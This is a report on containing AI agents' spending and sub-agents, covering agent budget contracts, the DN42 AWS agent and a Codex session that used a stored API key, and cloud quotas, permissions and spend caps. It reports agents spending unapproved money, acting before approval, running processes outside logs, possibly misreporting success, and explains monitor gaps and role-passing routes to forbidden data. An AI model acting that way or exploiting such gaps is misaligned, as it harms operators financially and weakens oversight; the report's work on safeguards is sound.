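The older freeze and kill commands are probably more useful for containment than the new controller, which mainly helps agents share a machine. AgentCgroup manages processor time and memory, so it would not have stopped the $47,000 loop, because two agents exchanging messages through a remote model use little of either.

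### Agent Contracts: budgets that parents divide

Ye and Tan apply inherited limits to spending. Each agent works under a contract, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ), whose seven parts set out what the agent should do and how much it may use. The tokens in its budget are the pieces of text that providers count to bill for model use, not access tokens.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
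| I, inputs | What the agent receives | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
| O, outputs | The form and minimum quality of the result | A summary, a list of issues and an approval decision, with 80% of issues correctly identified |
| S, skills | The tools and knowledge the agent may use | Data analysis, but no payment services |
| R, resources | A separate budget for each kind of use | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 in external costs |
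| T, time | A start time and a maximum duration | A 5 p.m. deadline, converted into a duration |
| Φ, success criteria | Weighted conditions for fulfilling the contract | All items processed, with accuracy above 95% |
| Ψ, termination conditions | Events that end the contract whether or not the work is done | One budget used up, or an outside cancellation |

A contract starts as a draft, becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. Using up any one budget ends the contract, so an agent cannot make up for going over its token budget with unused web searches.

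When an agent delegates, it writes contracts for its children. Ye and Tan's central rule, which they call a conservation law, is that the children's budgets for each kind of resource may not add up to more than the parent's (ΣRᵢ ≤ R_parent). Suppose a parent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000 for itself and gives three children 30,000 each. A child that starts five children of its own must divide its 30,000 among them. If every agent follows the rule, the tree's total budget stays at 100,000 however many agents it contains. Split evenly among 156 agents, that would be about 641 tokens each.

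Ye and Tan suggest that parent agents hold back 10–15% of their budget for coordination and surprises. A parent can divide the rest equally, by expected difficulty or by what its children request, and whatever a child leaves unspent returns to a common pool. Anthropic's spending cap also covers a whole query, but all the agents draw on a single shared budget, so one busy child could use it up before the others finish.

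Ye and Tan tested the scheme in four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two of Google's smaller models from 2025. In the first, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems, and another tested it and asked for revisions. Each pair attempted every problem twice, once under a contract and once without. The contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and the agents received running updates on how much they had used. Without a contract, they had unlimited tokens and six rounds.

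The contracts cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and made its variance 525 times smaller. The pairs solved 52.9% of the problems with contracts and 60.0% without. Ye and Tan note that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test on 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

The saving must have come from the lower limits on rounds and model calls, the updates about the budget, or both, and the experiment does not separate them. The token budget itself cannot explain the saving, because no contracted run reached the 50,000-token limit. Ye and Tan report an average of 3,461 tokens for these runs and a variance of 10.1 million, so none can have used more than about 30,000.

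In the second experiment, three agents (a researcher, an analyser and a reporter) shared a budget of 100,000 tokens to write about each of 50 topics. Ye and Tan found no violations of the conservation law. This was to be expected, because the law applies to the budgets that the software allocates, and software that checks the sum before allocating them can't break it. Actual use is harder to control. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

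The remaining experiments deal mainly with quality. On 50 logic puzzles, the success rate rose from 70% to 86% when the contract allowed more reasoning and time. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with quality thresholds and round limits produced results of similar quality with 23% fewer tokens. One agent without a contract got stuck in an evaluation loop and never submitted anything.

Ye and Tan acknowledge that the scheme cannot prevent overruns like the one in the second experiment. A model call's token count is available only when the call returns, so a monitor can block the next call but cannot cut the current one short. When many sub-agents work at once, each may have a call in progress when the shared budget runs out, so the possible overrun grows with the number of sub-agents.

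Ye and Tan use the term "soft enforcement" for telling an agent how much budget remains, because the agent may ignore it. For hard enforcement, they rely on a monitor outside the agent that checks the agent's resource use after every action and halts it if necessary. The monitor can strictly limit rounds, outside calls and elapsed time, but can limit total cost only approximately.

Hard enforcement also depends on the monitor being able to observe everything the agent uses. If an agent rents a server, the monitor may count a single outside call and miss the hourly charges that follow. The skills list has a similar weakness when one of the listed tools is a shell, since an agent can use a shell to do many things that aren't on the list. A proposal from September 2026 would instead check each new resource before an agent uses it.

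### Children that outlive their parents

The conservation law limits what children may spend, but Ye and Tan give no formal rule for what happens to children when their parent's contract ends. The simplest rule would be to stop every child along with its parent. That is probably right for a research helper, but it would be wrong for the scheduled price feed in the first section, because the company may have wanted the feed to outlast the agent that built it.

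Foster argues that this problem needs new rules because an orphaned child agent, unlike an ordinary child process running a fixed program, continues to choose new actions in pursuit of its goal. Stopping the agent may also destroy plans and knowledge that exist nowhere else, so Foster wants ways to save an agent's state and to weigh the value of letting it continue.

Foster thinks other things besides the budget should carry over when one agent delegates to another, including authority, constraints, deadlines, a record of where the work came from, accountability and the right to revoke access. A parent should be able to give a child some of its own permissions and later withdraw them. The price feed had no such link to the agent that created it.

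Agents might not follow such rules voluntarily, so Foster recommends enforcing the important ones outside the model, with a small, trusted piece of software that blocks any forbidden action the agent proposes. Checking that software is far easier than predicting everything a model might decide to do.

Steinder and Franke of IBM make a similar case in *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), comparing today's agent frameworks to the incompatible versions of Unix that existed before a common standard. They propose a platform on which agents could start sub-agents only through channels the platform controls. It would manage each agent from creation to termination and set quotas for tokens, tool calls, elapsed time and cost.

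Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, can check whether a container is responding and restart it if not. Steinder and Franke point out that such checks rely on a program reporting its condition truthfully, but an agent may claim success after failing. Kubernetes also adds capacity according to measures like processor load, and cannot detect when an agent plans the same work over and over. Steinder and Franke expect that engineers could soon build the lifecycle controls by extending existing systems, but think loop detection and cost accounting will take longer.

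Such a platform would still control only the sub-agents that agents start through it. An agent with a shell and a cloud credential can start them in other ways, so the operator would have to block those too.

Current products have not fully solved shutdown, even for sub-agents they start themselves. In Claude Code's agent teams feature, a lead session coordinates several separate Claude instances. Anthropic leaves this off by default and lists shutdown behaviour among the feature's known limitations.

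## May to July 2026: two agents that spent their operators' money

In May and July 2026, two people reported that their AI agents had run up charges their operators had not agreed to. One agent's charges came from cloud servers it had started, and the other's came from Python scripts it had started. Unlike the mining attributed to ROME, this spending had an obvious purpose, because both agents were trying to finish the jobs their operators had set.

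### The agent that tried to scan DN42

DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) is a private network that hobbyists run to practise with the technology behind the internet's main routes. Newcomers follow a guide and submit their details to a shared code repository, where volunteers review them.

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, a blog post by Lan Tian (13 May 2026), gives the fullest account of the case. On 9 May an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request in the repository, introducing itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join DN42 and index the network. It asked an administrator to do the registration because its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories. It set a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

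The volunteers pointed the agent to the guide and told it to ask its owner for permission. The owner agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post based on one by Lan Tian. Later that day the agent submitted a registration with a plan for the scan.

The agent proposed using five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers. AWS lists each one with 48 virtual processors, 192 GiB of memory and a 22.5 Gbps network connection. Together, the servers would scan an entire range of private addresses every hour, at 100 Gbps. The agent wrote that finishing quickly would keep its data gathering "unobtrusive".

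The plan could not have worked because the range was too large to scan. An address in IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, has 128 bits, and this range fixes only the first eight, which leaves 2^120 addresses. One DN42 member estimated that scanning a single block of 2^64 addresses at that speed would take on the order of a thousand years, and the range contains 2^56 such blocks, or about 72 quadrillion.

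The scan would also have been obtrusive, since many members use small rented servers with connections of 1 Gbps or less. DN42 allows scanning, but *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026), a bilingual copy of Lan Tian's post, explains that people customarily announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

The agent rented the servers without waiting for approval. It reminded the volunteers several times that the servers were already running and "consuming credits with each passing hour." InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* adds that the agent created load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions. It defined all this in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds a set of resources from one file. It then applied the template repeatedly, which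 duplicated the set. The agent also started a sub-agent to join the members' chat channel.

Some of the volunteers argued with the plan on its merits, and the agent revised parts of it. Others set out to waste the agent's tokens and its operator's AWS money. Lan Tian describes this as a silent consensus in the chat. They had the agent calculate scanning times and devise an opt-out procedure, and it ended up publishing a website that listed members' "Network Color and Happiness Level". One member sent it to a page of generated nonsense meant to trap AI programs, and the agent correctly replied that the page contained only random words.

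The operator stopped the agent after about a day, citing the charges on their card. They asked the volunteers to approve the registration anyway, and promised a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 Mbps. On 10 May someone claiming to be the operator emailed the mailing list asking for cryptocurrency donations towards a bill of $6,531.30. The members refused. According to the operator, AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people may take part.

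### What five servers should have cost

The five servers account for very little of that bill. Vantage's *m8g.8xlarge* gives a price of $1.43616 an hour for the 32-processor server in the same family. At the same price per processor, a 48-processor server costs about $2.154 an hour. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* lists the 192-processor version at $8.617 in AWS's us-east-1 region in April 2026, and a quarter of that is also $2.154. Five servers running for 24 hours would therefore have cost

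5 × 24 × $2.154 ≈ $258.50.

The reported bill was 25 times as much, which leaves about $6,270 for the duplicates and everything else. Even the reduced bill was seven times as much. One DN42 member mentioned 30 servers. If all 30 were the same type and ran for the whole day, they would have cost about $1,551, less than a quarter of the reported bill. Servers alone could explain that bill only if about 126 had run all day.

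The rest may have come from the load balancers, the functions or data leaving AWS, which AWS charges for separately. Lan Tian's post has a section on wasting the agent's outgoing traffic, so the volunteers may have added to the bill. Prices also vary by region. Members guessed that the servers were in Singapore, but Lan Tian does not give the region.

If the agent had asked its operator to approve five servers for a day, the operator could have agreed to the $258.50 price, and the repeated deployments would still have produced a much larger bill. An approval would have needed to cover the total number of servers or the total cost. InfoQ reports community estimates that a $5-a-month server could have handled the job.

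The record of the case rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. The agent's requests were public and several people discussed them as they arrived, so the record of them is fairly reliable, although Lan Tian edited the chat logs for formatting and relevance. The size of the bill is less certain because the figure comes from the operator, in an email asking strangers for money. One member had already suspected a scam on the first day, partly because the writing did not seem like an agent's. The operator later reported that the bill had been reduced, which makes fraud a little less likely because it weakened the case for donations, but that report also comes from the operator. The word "bankrupted" in the title is best read as a joke.

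### The Codex session that used a stored key

The July case involved an API key that the operator had not meant the agent to use. A developer posting as dev112 described it on OpenAI's community forum in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. In mid-July, dev112 divided a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions running GPT-5.6 Sol. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which includes a limited amount of use. OpenAI also sells access by the token through an API, an interface that other software can call with a key.

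Each session had a brief to keep working until its batch was complete. The brief prohibited several things, including using the ChatGPT website, but did not mention the metered API because dev112 had not thought to forbid something they had no plan to use. They had also spent years using Claude Code, which in their experience always stopped and asked before spending money, and they expected Codex to do the same.

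One session wrote Python scripts that sent the work to the metered API. The scripts took the API key from a file named .env, where dev112's application kept its settings. dev112 first wrote that this file was in the agent's working folder, but later in the thread corrected that to say the file was in the project's top folder, and the agent had gone up a few levels to use it. The file also held a key for Google's Gemini models, and the scripts included an option to use Gemini instead of OpenAI.

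The agent did this methodically but took no comparable care over the cost. It checked that it could find the API's address, and it wrote the script for the next stage while the first requests were pending. It designed that script to run only once all 1,367 results from an earlier stage existed, and not to overwrite existing files.

OpenAI's billing export shows 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, all through one key. The dashboard showed a cost of about $453 for the day, or roughly 24 cents a request. OpenAI automatically charged dev112's card three times during the incident, for a total of $329.25. Google also billed for use of the Gemini key, but dev112's live application used the same key, so dev112 could not work out the agent's share.

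Before the incident, dev112 had set a monthly spending limit of $600 for the organisation's account, with alerts at 80% and 100%. The account's spending for July was $812.47.

Codex's request log showed none of the metered calls, according to dev112, who found the spending on the billing dashboard. The calls came from Python processes that the agent had started, and Codex logged only its own requests. OpenAI can keep a separate log of API requests, but dev112 had not turned it on, and it does not cover requests made before it is enabled. When OpenAI's support staff asked for example request IDs, dev112 could not provide any.

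The session's transcript was more useful because it contained the scripts' code and a progress note in Korean about six trial requests that were awaiting API responses. Someone reading the transcript as it was produced could have caught the spending that day, but all ten sessions were running unattended.

This is one user's account, but it is well documented, with a billing export, invoices, screenshots and numbered extracts from the transcript. An OpenAI employee replied that the company was reviewing the case, and OpenAI then closed the thread without publishing any findings. The evidence from the request log is weaker than it first appears, because dev112 later mentioned in the thread that the log for the period had been rotated out before they thought to save it. That makes it hard to check that the calls were missing from the log, though their absence is what one would expect if separate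 processes made them.

The order of events is also less certain than the post's title suggests. According to dev112, the session hit its subscription limit and then wrote the scripts to get around it. But dev112's own line references place the code for the first script at the very start of the saved transcript and the limit notice at the very end, more than 4,400 lines later. A session that has used up its allowance also cannot write code unless somebody buys more, because writing code requires model calls.

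The saved transcript may be missing an earlier limit. If there was no earlier limit, the agent probably wrote the scripts while it still had some allowance left, perhaps because an API is a convenient way to process thousands of images. It would still have spent money without asking, but the case would be poor evidence that agents look for ways around a limit.

### What the operators had allowed and what they could see

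The DN42 operator gave the agent an AWS key for the job, with full access according to InfoQ. The agent was therefore allowed to rent servers, though nobody had agreed on an amount. The Codex session could read the file containing the API key, but nobody had either permitted or forbidden it to use the key. Both operators had given their agents written prohibitions, none of which covered money. The DN42 agent would not write code in a repository until its owner agreed, but it rented a cluster of servers, and there is no sign that it asked about the cost first.

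The DN42 agent openly and repeatedly mentioned the running servers in a public discussion, so the volunteers knew about them before the operator knew about the bill. The operator found out from a card charge about a day later. Checking the AWS billing page earlier might not have helped much, because its figures can be up to a day old. In the Codex case, the dashboard showed the spending, but dev112 had no particular reason to look because they believed the sessions were running on a subscription.

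No spending limit ended either episode. The DN42 operator stopped the agent by hand. In their message, they did not mention deleting the servers, which would have kept costing money until someone did. The Codex scripts' last known batch ran until 23:22 UTC on 19 July. Afterwards, dev112 stopped the Codex processes and disabled and replaced the keys in the file, but does not say whether the scripts had already finished.

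If the operator's figures are right, AWS absorbed about $4,637 of the DN42 bill, or 71%, and the operator owed the rest. OpenAI closed dev112's first support case without compensation, citing its terms of use, and Google gave a similar answer about the Gemini charges. When OpenAI closed the forum thread, dev112 had not reported a refund from either company.

### Who was at fault

The DN42 operator told the community that a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. This was a poor reason to bill volunteers who had neither sold nor run the agent, but it has more merit as a complaint about the agent.

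Both agents had enough information to realise that they were spending someone else's money. The DN42 agent mentioned the cost itself, and it had shown that it could ask its owner for permission. One forum member compared dev112's case to an agent that tries one way of connecting to GitHub, a code-hosting site, and switches to another when the first fails. In reply, dev112 said that they want agents to do that, but that none of those switches costs money. If dev112's experience is typical, Claude Code's habit of asking suggests that developers can train or design an agent to treat spending differently.

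Another member called the incident a user error and compared the agent to someone who is asked to wash the dishes and lets themselves in with the key under the rug. A closer comparison might be a cleaner who finds the owner's bank card and orders a dishwasher. Most people would blame the cleaner, even if the owner should have put the card away.

Operators can be held responsible without excusing the agents. An operator chooses which keys an agent can reach, and is the only one who knows what the job is worth. The DN42 operator gave the agent an unrestricted key and apparently set no budget, for a task they seem not to have understood. InfoQ argues that controls available for years would have blocked the servers, and quotes Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant: "Guardrails first, autonomy second." The DN42 operator reportedly concluded that they needed a better agent next time, but they also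 promised a restricted key, which is the more useful change.

This criticism fits dev112 less well, because keeping keys in a settings file is ordinary practice and dev112 had set a spending limit and two alerts. They still accepted responsibility for the setup and regretted assuming that one company's agent would behave like another's. Relying on an agent to ask first is risky even when it always has, because the next model or product may not.

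OpenAI's handling of the spending limit is the hardest part of its role to defend. A customer who enters $600 in a field labelled as a limit can reasonably expect the bill to stop there. OpenAI also sold both the subscription that ran out and the metered service that the scripts used. dev112 briefly wondered whether this was the business model and dismissed the idea, but still thought a switch from one to the other should require a human's consent. They did not allege a malfunction because they could not see how the limit was meant to work.

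A working limit would have helped only partly. Without the $453 the agent spent, dev112's July bill would have been about $359. A hard cap at $600 would have cut the actual total by $212.47, less than half of the agent's spending. If the cap had taken effect before the end of the month, it might also have cut off dev112's own application.

The complaint against AWS is that its billing data is slow and its defaults are too permissive. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work there, told Schmidt that AWS should make billing at least "semi realtime", because its budget controls depend on figures that arrive a day late. InfoQ pairs the DN42 case with one Schmidt described, in which attackers stole a small agency's keys and ran up $14,000 of AI model use in a day. The agency had meant to use only a cheap model, but in 2025 AWS had removed a setting that kept other models off by default.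 An agent with the same keys could have made the same calls. The DN42 operator, though, does not appear to have set any limit for AWS to enforce, and so seems to bear most of the responsibility in that case.

One forum member proposed that Codex should ask for approval whenever it moves from subscription use to metered use, and that each approval should cover a fixed sum so that people don't just click through. The idea appealed to dev112, but they pointed out that it would not have prevented their own bill. Codex had stopped at the subscription limit and offered a choice between waiting and paying, and nobody chose to pay. The scripts called the API directly, so they never reached that prompt. Stopping them, dev112 argued, would require OpenAI to enforce a budget on each key or the operator to keep the key where the agent could not read it.

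## Cloud quotas, permissions and budgets: what each can stop, and how soon

Cloud providers already offer several ways to stop spending like the DN42 agent's. Permissions, organisation-wide denials and quotas apply before a resource exists. They work immediately but do not measure money. An event log records the resource's creation, and budget tools respond to its cost but can take a day to do so.

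### Permissions

When a request reaches the control plane, the provider checks whether the identity behind it may perform the requested action. AWS does this through Identity and Access Management (IAM). An IAM policy allows or denies specific actions, such as starting a server, and can add conditions, such as which types of server. AWS refuses any action that no policy allows, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure organise permissions differently but make the same kind of check.

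Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. This is harder with an agent because nobody can list its steps in advance. An agent with too few permissions gets stuck, which tempts operators to grant everything, as the DN42 operator did.

The cloud provider checks permissions on every request, before creating anything that costs money. But permissions don't limit how many resources an agent can create, so a policy that lets it start one small server also lets it start a hundred.

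### How a new machine can have more authority than the agent

Like a Lambda function, a server often needs a role to do things such as read files from the company's storage. Any program on the server can usually obtain temporary credentials for that role. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that AWS requires one permission to launch a server and another to pass it a particular role. Google Cloud likewise requires a separate permission to attach a service account, its term for an identity that software uses.

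The second permission can let an agent reach data that its own permissions don't cover. Suppose an agent may start servers but may not read the customer database, and the account also contains a reporting role that can read it. If the agent may pass any role, it can start a server with the reporting role and a start-up script that copies the database, and AWS would allow every step. The agent might do this without bad intent, because a narrower role produced an error and a broader one worked.

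Zhu and Wang note that the same authorised request can produce a machine with a narrow read-only role or one attached to a much broader identity. Both cost the same, so the difference would not appear on the bill.

The usual remedy is to let the agent pass only one or two named roles. AWS also lists passing a role among the permissions involved in setting up an automatic budget action. But limiting which roles the agent can pass covers only new resources. An agent that can change an existing function's code or run commands on an existing server can use the role already attached to it. An operator therefore has to restrict changes to existing functions and servers too.

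### Organisation-wide denials

A company with several AWS accounts can group them into an organisation and attach service control policies (SCPs) to those accounts. An SCP sets the maximum permissions anyone in a member account can have, without granting any itself, so even an agent with administrator rights there cannot exceed it. SCPs don't restrict the organisation's management account, so that account is a bad place to run an agent.

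Google Cloud has organisation policies that restrict what its projects may create, and Azure Policy can refuse a virtual machine whose size is not on an approved list. All of these controls act when a resource is requested. Logan Kelly of Waxell, which sells controls for agents, says that AWS checks SCPs and quotas against the request, not a bill.

An SCP that blocks expensive servers limits the cost of each server but not the total. Schmidt, the AWS consultant, recommends one, and InfoQ quotes his reasoning: "An agent that can only launch small instances caps its own damage." At the DN42 servers' price per processor, a two-processor server costs about nine cents an hour, so about 3,000 of them would match the DN42 agent's reported hourly spending. An agent that reapplies a template in a loop could create many small servers, so the operator also needs to limit their number.

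### Quotas

Quotas provide that limit. They can cap operations as well as resources, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas*. For ordinary servers, AWS caps the total number of virtual processors in each Region (a geographic group of data centres). The DN42 agent's five servers had 240 processors in total. If they all ran in one Region, the account's quota there must have been at least 240. A quota of 32 would have blocked even the first server, which had 48.

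A quota is a hard cap on how many units of a resource an account can hold at one time, not on how much it spends. An agent that stays just under its quota can run for months, and one that deletes a server can start another. Because quotas apply per Region, an agent with access to ten Regions can use ten times as much. Each service also has its own quotas, so a low limit on servers doesn't restrict serverless functions.

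Cloud providers set quotas partly to share out capacity, and they raise them on request. An agent with the right permission can request an increase itself, and AWS approves some increases automatically. An operator who relies on a quota should therefore deny the agent that permission.

In Kubernetes, the operator of a cluster divides it into namespaces and sets a resource quota on each, for example 20 processors, 64 GB of memory and 30 pods (a pod is one or more containers that run together). The cluster rejects any new pod that would take its namespace over the quota. The quota counts the resources that pods request, and Linux control groups then hold each running container to its own limit. The quota is also a hard cap, but an agent with permission to create namespaces can create one with no quota. The quota also doesn't count servers that the agent rents directly from the cloud provider.

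Model providers limit requests or tokens per minute. These limits stop sudden bursts better than steady spending. The 62.2 million tokens in the Codex case average about 43,000 a minute over a full day, a rate that a provider might allow an ordinary business customer.

### Event logs and creation alerts

The event log is the first place a successful request shows up. AWS CloudTrail records a server launch or model call within minutes, according to InfoQ, while the cost appears in billing data about a day later. Google Cloud and Azure also log control-plane changes by default. An operator can set a rule that sends a message or runs a function when a chosen event occurs, such as the creation of a server or CloudFormation stack.

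A server-creation alert sends the same message whether the server costs nine cents or $30 an hour, unless the rule also checks the server type. Ordinary automation creates servers too, so in a busy account the alerts may arrive so often that people stop reading them, much as Claude Code users paid less attention to permission requests the more they saw. These alerts work best in an account where almost no activity is expected.

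The log can distinguish an agent's requests from an engineer's only if the agent has its own identity. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported in December 2026 that AWS had previewed identities for individual agents.

### What a delay costs

For an agent that spends at a steady rate, the amount it spends before somebody stops it is roughly

overspend ≈ spending rate × (detection delay + response delay).

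The DN42 bill of $6,531 over about a day works out to about $272 an hour. The table shows what each total delay would cost at that rate.

| Time from first charge to full stop | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | A creation alert that triggers an automatic shutdown | $45 |
| 8 to 12 hours | The usual gap between updates of AWS Budgets | $2,177 to $3,266 |
| 24 hours | Billing data that arrive a day late | $6,531 |
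| 48 hours | A cost dashboard that hides the latest two days | $13,063 |

Responding to a problem can take much longer than detecting it. If an alert arrives in five minutes but the engineer who receives it sleeps for another seven hours, the cost is about $1,928. So a fast alert at night does little to limit the cost unless a program can act on it.

The steady rate is a simplification, since the DN42 agent deployed its template repeatedly and its spending probably sped up during the day. If the rate had climbed evenly from zero and produced the same total, the first ten minutes would have cost about 31 cents, making early detection even more valuable. The formula doesn't work for purchases that commit the money at once. For example, a single request can commit an account to a set level of spending for one or three years under an AWS Savings Plan, and only a control that applies before the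 purchase can stop that.

Blocking new servers does not reduce what the existing ones cost, so the response also has to shut those down to end the charges.

### The stolen keys and the $14,000 bill

The same formula applies when people do the spending. The three-person agency in the $14,000 theft that Schmidt described normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. In July 2026 attackers took access keys from one of its servers and used them to call Claude models through Bedrock, an AWS service that sells access to many companies' AI models. The keys were static, so they worked until somebody revoked them, and they allowed full access to Bedrock. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that used Claude Haiku, and expected a bill of less than $100.

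This came to about $583 an hour, twice the DN42 rate, and the attackers did not need to start any servers. InfoQ contrasts this with cryptocurrency mining, in which a thief has to set up machines and avoid detection for days. A thief can resell stolen model access immediately. Blocking large servers would have had no effect, and an alert on new servers would not have fired. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have helped a lot, although the attackers could still have run up a smaller bill.

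AWS's automatic detection of unusual spending would not have helped either, because it did not cover outside companies' models on Bedrock, including Claude, until 19 August (AWS, 2026).

### Budget alerts and anomaly detection

A budget alert is a notice that recorded spending has passed a set amount. AWS updates its Budgets data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before it sends an alert. Alerts lag because AWS bills for a resource some time after the customer uses it. Google Cloud's detailed costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer. Azure's billing exports usually update daily, according to Cloudaware's *Data Health & Freshness*. The cost-tracking company Vantage hides the latest two days from its reports by default because much of the data is still incomplete.

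Anomaly detection looks for unusual spending patterns instead of checking spending against a fixed amount. AWS's version sends an alert that ranks the likely causes by service, account, Region and type of use. IT Brief UK reported that Google added a similar tool in July 2026, which lists the three billing items most responsible for an abnormal daily trend. These tools can catch overspending that no one set a threshold for. But they still depend on cost data, and an agent's new account has no normal pattern to compare with.

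Budget alerts are still useful for catching costs that build up slowly. The price-feed function in the first section would have added its computing costs gradually, so a daily or weekly figure would come soon enough to catch them, if they were large enough to notice.

### Automatic budget actions

AWS can also respond to a budget threshold. *Configuring budget actions* describes three responses: attaching an IAM policy that denies further creation, attaching an SCP that does the same for a whole account, or targeting specific servers and databases. The customer chooses whether each response runs automatically or waits for approval.

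These actions are poorly suited to containing an agent's descendants. The two kinds of denial block new resources but leave existing ones running. The third can stop running servers, but only those the operator specified in advance, which excludes any the agent starts later. A company's central account also can't use it on servers in another account. So an agent that created 50 servers before spending reached the threshold could keep all of them running, and AWS would only block it from creating more.

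AWS also lifts the denials at the start of each budget period, according to *AWS announces new budget actions*, while actions on specific servers stay in effect. If a monthly budget blocks an agent on 30 October and nobody investigates, the agent can start creating resources again two days later.

Budget Controls, an open-source add-on from AWS, partly fills the gap. It sends an email when spending reaches 80% of the budget, and at 90% it starts a workflow that takes whatever action the account owner has specified. It originally covered only servers, but an update extended it to some databases, machine-learning notebooks and search clusters. It uses a second AWS service to monitor resource configurations, so the operator doesn't need to list every resource beforehand. But it still can't act until AWS Budgets detects the spending.

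### Shutting off billing

A more drastic option is to disconnect a Google Cloud project from its billing account, which stops every service in the project, including free ones. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how to automate this. A budget sends its notices to a small function, which disconnects the project if the cost exceeds the budget.

This reaches descendants that nobody knows about, if they are in the same project. But Google warns that notices arrive late and that the method does not guarantee spending will stay within the budget. The function also needs powerful billing permissions, which makes it an attractive target for an agent or an intruder.

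Google's Python version of the function that disables billing has a simulation setting, which is on by default to prevent accidents. Unless the operator changes it, the function only logs "Billing disabled. (Simulated)" and the charges continue. Operators should test the function before they need it.

Azure has a spending limit that disables a subscription when its included credit runs out. Microsoft does not offer it on pay-as-you-go subscriptions, where a budget can send a notice or trigger a script but does not stop anything by itself.

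### The hard caps of 2026

In 2026, AWS and Google each introduced a setting that stops spending at a chosen amount, which customers had requested for years. Google previewed its spend caps in July and made them generally available in November, when it also added an API for managing them, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

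A spend cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month. It uses an estimate based on list prices so that it can act faster than the normal billing system. When the estimate passes the cap, Google blocks new requests to that service. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, Google's agent platform, Cloud Run (which runs containers) and Cloud Run functions. A cap could therefore stop a forgotten function like the price feed, but it would not stop rented virtual machines, which were the core of the DN42 agent's plan.

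Google lets requests in progress finish, and it bills the customer for anything spent before the cap takes effect. It suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. The cap lifts automatically at the start of the next month, so a runaway function that stopped on the 20th can resume on the 1st. If an engineer lifts the cap by hand to get a website working again, it does not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount, so the agent's function may run without a cap until the next month.

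AWS announced its spend limits on 16 September. They cover a whole project, which makes them broader than Google's. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops all its resources. The lowest limit is $20, or the customer's estimated spending if that is higher. AWS keeps the data for 90 days, then permanently deletes it if the customer has done nothing.

The AWS documentation describes the limit as the most that a customer will pay. It also mentions usage "not charged" before AWS pauses a project, which suggests that AWS absorbs at least some of the overrun. If so, the limit protects the customer's money better than Google's version does, but this does not show how quickly the resources stop. An agent may be able to keep using them after the bill reaches the cap.

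Customers can add earlier stages. About seven days before a project would reach its limit, AWS can stop new resources from launching, and about four days before, it can pause the most expensive ones already running. It pauses a server by saving a copy of its disks and then terminating it. These stages suit costs that build up over a week, but an agent that could spend the whole amount overnight would reach all of them at about the same time.

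In early December 2026 the AWS limits were still available to only some customers. On 4 December the consultancy Convective advised clients in *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* that AWS did not sell a hard limit, which was true for most of those clients.

Some narrower AWS services have had stricter caps. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a cap for rented quantum computers that rejects any task that would cost more than the remaining budget. AWS can do this because it can calculate the price of a quantum task before running it. A server's total cost isn't known when it starts, because it depends on how long the server runs.

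### Limits on model use, and other controls for agents

OpenAI's monthly spending limit did not stop the spending in the Codex case. Google lets customers set a spend cap on the Gemini API, subject to the delays already described. At the start of December, AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which lets administrators set a dollar limit for each user and group. Ross Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reports that administrators can block further spending when someone reaches the limit. AWS's press release on PR Newswire, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*, adds that the gateway enforces budgets before a request reaches the model. This makes the budget a hard cap on requests sent through the gateway.

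Prepayment is simpler. Individual users of Kiro, AWS's coding agent, can buy credits starting at $5 and stop when the credits run out, according to Kiro's *Set a cap on overage spend, or pre-pay for it*. A prepaid balance is a hard cap unless the provider automatically charges the card for more, as OpenAI did three times in the Codex case.

In August 2026, AWS let administrators of Amazon Quick, its workplace assistant, limit each person's "agent hours". Quick blocks new use once a person reaches the limit (AWS, *Amazon Quick now supports per-user resource limits*, 2026). In December, AWS added budgets for AI services and an estimated cost for each agent on its agent platform (Control Cloud, *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*). The estimates help an operator find an expensive agent but do not stop it.

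Greenlight, which AWS also previewed in December, checks actions instead of costs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that it blocks an agent's tool calls if they break the company's rules. Customers write the rules in plain language, and the service turns them into formal ones. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that it also looks for combinations of access that would allow an unintended action. Such a check ought to find combinations like the server with the reporting role, but AWS has not yet made the service generally available, and there is little evidence of how well it works.

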